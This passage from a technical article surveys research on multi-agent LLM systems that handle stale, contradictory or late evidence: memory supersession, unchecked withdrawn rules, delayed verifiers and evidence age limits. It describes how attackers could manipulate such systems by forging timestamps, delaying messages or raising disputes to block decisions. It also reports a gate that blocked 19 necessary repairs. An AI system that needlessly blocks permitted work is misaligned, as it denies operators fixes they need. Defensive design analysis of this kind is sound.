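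However, the text that the answering model read still contained the old statement. To measure the effect, Murshed compared two search methods that returned the same first statement for every question, but only one of them removed the superseded versions.

| What the answering model read | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions removed | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Current version first, old versions kept | 32.7% | 68.4% |
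| Old versions kept, with the year of each shown | 98.3% | 95.7% |

A gate that detects a contradiction and forwards both records to the agents could do similar damage. It should remove the stale record or at least show the dates. Showing the dates takes almost no effort, but it works only if they are right. Murshed also scrambled the timestamps and, separately, the order of arrival.

| Rule | Both correct | Timestamps scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
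|---|---|---|---|
| Put the latest timestamp first | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Keep whichever version arrived last | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Replace a version only if the new timestamp is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

Each rule fails when the signal it relies on is unreliable. An attacker who can write timestamps would defeat the first and third rules, and one who can only delay messages would defeat the second. In a milder test, the older version of the fact arrived after the newer one for a quarter of the facts. The second rule overwrote the newer version with the older one, which left no contradiction to detect, and its score fell to 72.9%. A gate therefore needs a timestamp that the sender can't alter, and should keep superseded records at least long enough to notice a late arrival.

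The gate also has to recognise when two records concern the same thing. The second rule matched facts by the subject's full name, and its score fell from 97.2% to 16.9% when later statements used a short form of the name. Matching similar spellings, both when storing statements and when reading the question, raised the score to 83.1%. Server records have the same problem if one agent writes "db-2" and another writes "the backup database".

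A check can also work but have no effect because the system doesn't use its result. In a smaller test on 150 facts, the memory product Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. The search put the current version of a fact first for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% after Murshed changed it to use them.

These statements were generated from templates and dated only by year, and Murshed tested only two answering models. The exact percentages wouldn't apply to server logs, but the dependence on a trustworthy clock should.

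### A correct link to a withdrawn record

A link to a source can be correct even when the source is out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests agents that inherit six one-line memories about a company, each linked to its source record. According to one memory, a targeted discount hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. A later record withdraws the ban. The memory's link to its original source is still correct, and an agent that follows it also receives the later record. But the agent can follow only two of the six links before it decides how to respond to a competitor's price cut.

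The agents seldom checked the ban. In the main run, with six models, they followed its link in 20.1% of episodes, whereas picking two links at random would have included it in 33%. When Nakayashiki removed only the ban from the memory, they followed the link in 66.9% of episodes. Agents are apparently less likely to check a memory that reads like a settled rule.

After the ban was withdrawn, only 34 of 150 decisions followed the current record. All 32 agents that happened to check the record followed it, but only 2 of the 118 others did. Redirecting one of the two checks to the ban raised the number of decisions that followed the record from 34 to 145. Ten other models showed the same pattern, with a gain of 62 points.

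The redirected check relied on the experimenter's knowledge of which memory was stale, which a working system wouldn't have. A simple instruction did just as well without that knowledge. Nakayashiki told the agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a test with three such limits in memory, one of them stale, the share of decisions that followed the current record rose by 89.3 points. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not clearly change what agents checked. With four checks instead of two, agents followed the link to the ban in 88.7% of episodes.

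Nakayashiki built the scenarios so that the withdrawn ban covered the most tempting action, so they don't show how common such cases are. A gate shouldn't let the reporting agent choose what to recheck. If the gate can compare hashes, as EA-Graph does, it can recheck every source with little computation. If each check needs a person or a slow query, the gate can start with records that would permit or forbid the proposed action. Before a restart, for example, it would check whether the rule against restarting during backups is still in force.

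### Beliefs that go wrong midway

Bezerra and Yamazaki tested whether small language models can do this reasoning themselves as reports arrive. Their 350 robotics scenarios fall into seven groups of 50, including new contradictions, contradictions that a later correction resolves, late or stale evidence, and sources of unequal reliability. A reference program calculates the correct belief after every report, which lets them score the models at every step, not just the last.

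In the benchmark, a report is stale if it describes an earlier state of the equipment, regardless of when it arrives. Each report carries a number, called an epoch, that identifies the state it describes. A late report still counts if its epoch is current, so evidence isn't discarded for being slow. In a working system, though, somebody has to notice that a new epoch has begun.

When two sources contradict each other, their reliability can determine which to believe. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.5 reports a fault at 0.9 confidence, and a fully reliable source reports "normal" at 0.75. The benchmark's formula reduces the first source's effective accuracy to 0.7 and leaves the second's at 0.75. The correct belief is therefore 56% "normal", even though the fault report was more confident.

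The models didn't use this information consistently. In the scenarios where reliability should matter, deleting the provenance fields, which include reliability, raised the share of steps on which Qwen2.5-7B named the right state by 20 percentage points, though its probabilities moved slightly further from the reference. A fixed program named the right state on 85.6% of steps when it weighted reports by reliability, and on 76.8% when it used confidence alone. That comparison favours reliability because the reference answers also use it, but a gate would still do better to apply the formula in code than to give a model the numbers.

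Beliefs often went wrong partway through a scenario. With three of the four main evidence formats, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 20–25% after the third report, which usually introduced the contradiction or the weak counterevidence, then returned to 62–81% after the fourth. With the remaining format, it never fell below 64%. Part of the recovery may come from a change in the mix of scenarios, since they average 3.3 reports each and not all reach a fourth.

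A test that scored only the final belief would miss this failure, which would affect a group that acted after the third report. Waiting for one more report would often have helped, at least in these artificial scenarios and with this 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models might not show the same dip.

### Corrections that overshoot

Waiting has its own danger if the group corrects its current belief using an old error. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a verifier that pushes agents back towards the truth but responds to what they believed several rounds earlier. Leaving aside the agents' influence on each other, the error $e$ changes as

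$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \beta\, e_{t-\delta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the correction and $\delta$ is the delay in rounds.

Suppose a group has been overestimating a distance by 10 metres, the correction strength is 0.8 and the delay is two rounds. The verifier subtracts 8 metres three times in a row because it is still responding to the original error. The group's error falls from 10 metres to 2, −6, −14 and then −15.6, before swinging back to more than 21. With a strength of 0.3, the error overshoots zero by only 2.6 metres and then shrinks towards zero.

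The error dies away only if

$$0 < \beta < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}$$

| Delay in rounds | Greatest safe strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

At a delay of two rounds, the limit on the correction's strength is the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618. If messages between agents are also two rounds late, the same limit applies to the combined strength of the correction and the agents' pull on each other.

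In the equation, the error can grow without limit, which a probability can't do. Itkin also simulated a verifier whose push levels off for large errors. Lasting oscillations appeared at the first strength tested above the predicted limit, which exceeded it by 1.7%.

Experiments with language models support a weaker claim than this. In one, three agents estimated eight numerical quantities. A program with access to the answers calculated a correction of half the error, and the agents were prompted to follow it. At most 4% of runs swung clearly to both sides of the truth when the correction was immediate, compared with 58–100%, depending on the model, when it came five rounds late. The oscillation was built into the corrections that the agents followed, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary fact-checking produces one.

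The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (June 2026) claimed that the effect vanishes when agents answer factual questions from evidence. A late correction can push a distance estimate past the truth, because the estimate can be too high or too low. A factual answer can't overshoot in this way, so on this argument an agent that reaches the truth stays there.

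Itkin's September revision limits that argument to groups in which nothing keeps pushing agents back towards the error. If a faulty or adversarial agent keeps doing this, the error can rise and fall repeatedly without dropping below zero. In one of Itkin's examples, it cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

A new study of 400 factual questions left open whether grounded answers are immune. Three agents answered alongside four others that never abandoned their wrong answers, and a verifier responded either immediately or five rounds late. The three agents abstained so often that the late verifier could have made the swings in accuracy larger or smaller, depending on how one scores abstentions.

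When a late result arrives, a gate can probably avoid this kind of overshoot by removing the faulty item and recalculating the belief from the remaining evidence, rather than pushing the current belief away from the old error. Removing the same item again then has no effect. This method is inferred from the equation and has not been tested, and it doesn't undo any action the group took in the meantime.

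### What a tight age limit throws away

An age limit that keeps out stale evidence can also exclude sound evidence that is slow to arrive. This drawback follows from the rule itself, and the figures here are worked examples rather than measurements.

Suppose a gate admits only readings less than ten minutes old, and a full disk test takes 25 minutes. If the gate counts age from the start of the test, the result is too old by the time the test finishes. No agent can then reach full coverage if the server's list requires that test. If the list leaves it out, the group relies on quicker checks, such as test requests, which a server with a failing disk may still answer.

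A better limit depends on how fast the fact changes. If a fact changes at random, once every $\tau$ on average, the chance that it has changed within a time $L$ of the reading is $1-e^{-L/\tau}$. To keep this chance at or below $p$, the limit should be

$$L = -\tau\ln(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 5%, the limit is about 37 hours for a setting that changes once every 30 days and about 15 seconds for a load that changes every five minutes.

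The drawback is that somebody has to estimate $\tau$, and the estimate is least reliable during an incident, when it matters most, because settings that normally change once a month may then change hourly. An attacker could also alter the setting just after a reading and have up to 37 hours before the reading expires. The gate can guard against this by ending the limit early when a trusted log records a change, much as a new epoch does in Bezerra and Yamazaki's benchmark. But anyone who can forge such an entry can make all the earlier evidence expire at once.

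### Contradictions raised to block a decision

If the gate defers whenever admitted readings conflict, an adversary can stop a restart with one conflicting reading, then send another after each dispute ends. Convincing the group that the server is healthy would be much harder, because the adversary would have to forge enough readings to outweigh the honest agents' evidence.

This too is an inference, although it is consistent with the result from the corrupted cyberattack detector, whose inflated confidence made models decline to answer more often. In a short demonstration by Bezerra and Yamazaki, a robot first reported a gauge as normal at 0.82 confidence and then as abnormal at 0.77. The second report alone changed the program's decision from "monitor" to "verify". No attack was involved, and verifying was a sensible response, but an attacker could trigger it on purpose. He and Yu's early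 gate blocked 19 necessary repairs, which shows that too much caution can do harm even without an attacker.

One reply is to limit how long a dispute can delay a decision. Suppose a wrong decision causes 100 units of harm, each minute of delay causes 4, and a fresh reading would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to 5%. The reading would prevent 45 units of harm on average, so the gate should wait at most about 11 minutes for it. After that, the gate applies a default that the designer chose in advance.

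An attacker who wants the default outcome only has to keep the dispute going until the deadline. If the default is to leave the server alone, an attacker can use this to hide a failure, and if the default is to restart it, an attacker can cause an outage. The designer has to decide which attacker is more dangerous, and may need a different default for each kind of action.

A fresh observation is usually the stronger reply. The gate takes a reading from a source neither side controls and uses it to settle the disputed point. It then does not reopen the dispute on the refuted source's word until there is new evidence of a change. The reading should settle only that point. In a side test by Bezerra and Yamazaki, a fixed program replaced every next action a model proposed. It corrected an unjustified proposal in 14.3% of decisions but overrode a defensible one in 49.4%.

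Fresh readings take time and put load on the system, and nobody can take a fresh reading of a past event. An attacker can also use them up. If a gate can take only two readings per round for six claims, an attacker who disputes two claims can leave the other four unchecked. Limiting how many readings each source can trigger prevents this, unless the attacker can register under several names. The same limit could also stop an honest agent that has correctly reported two failures from getting a third one checked.
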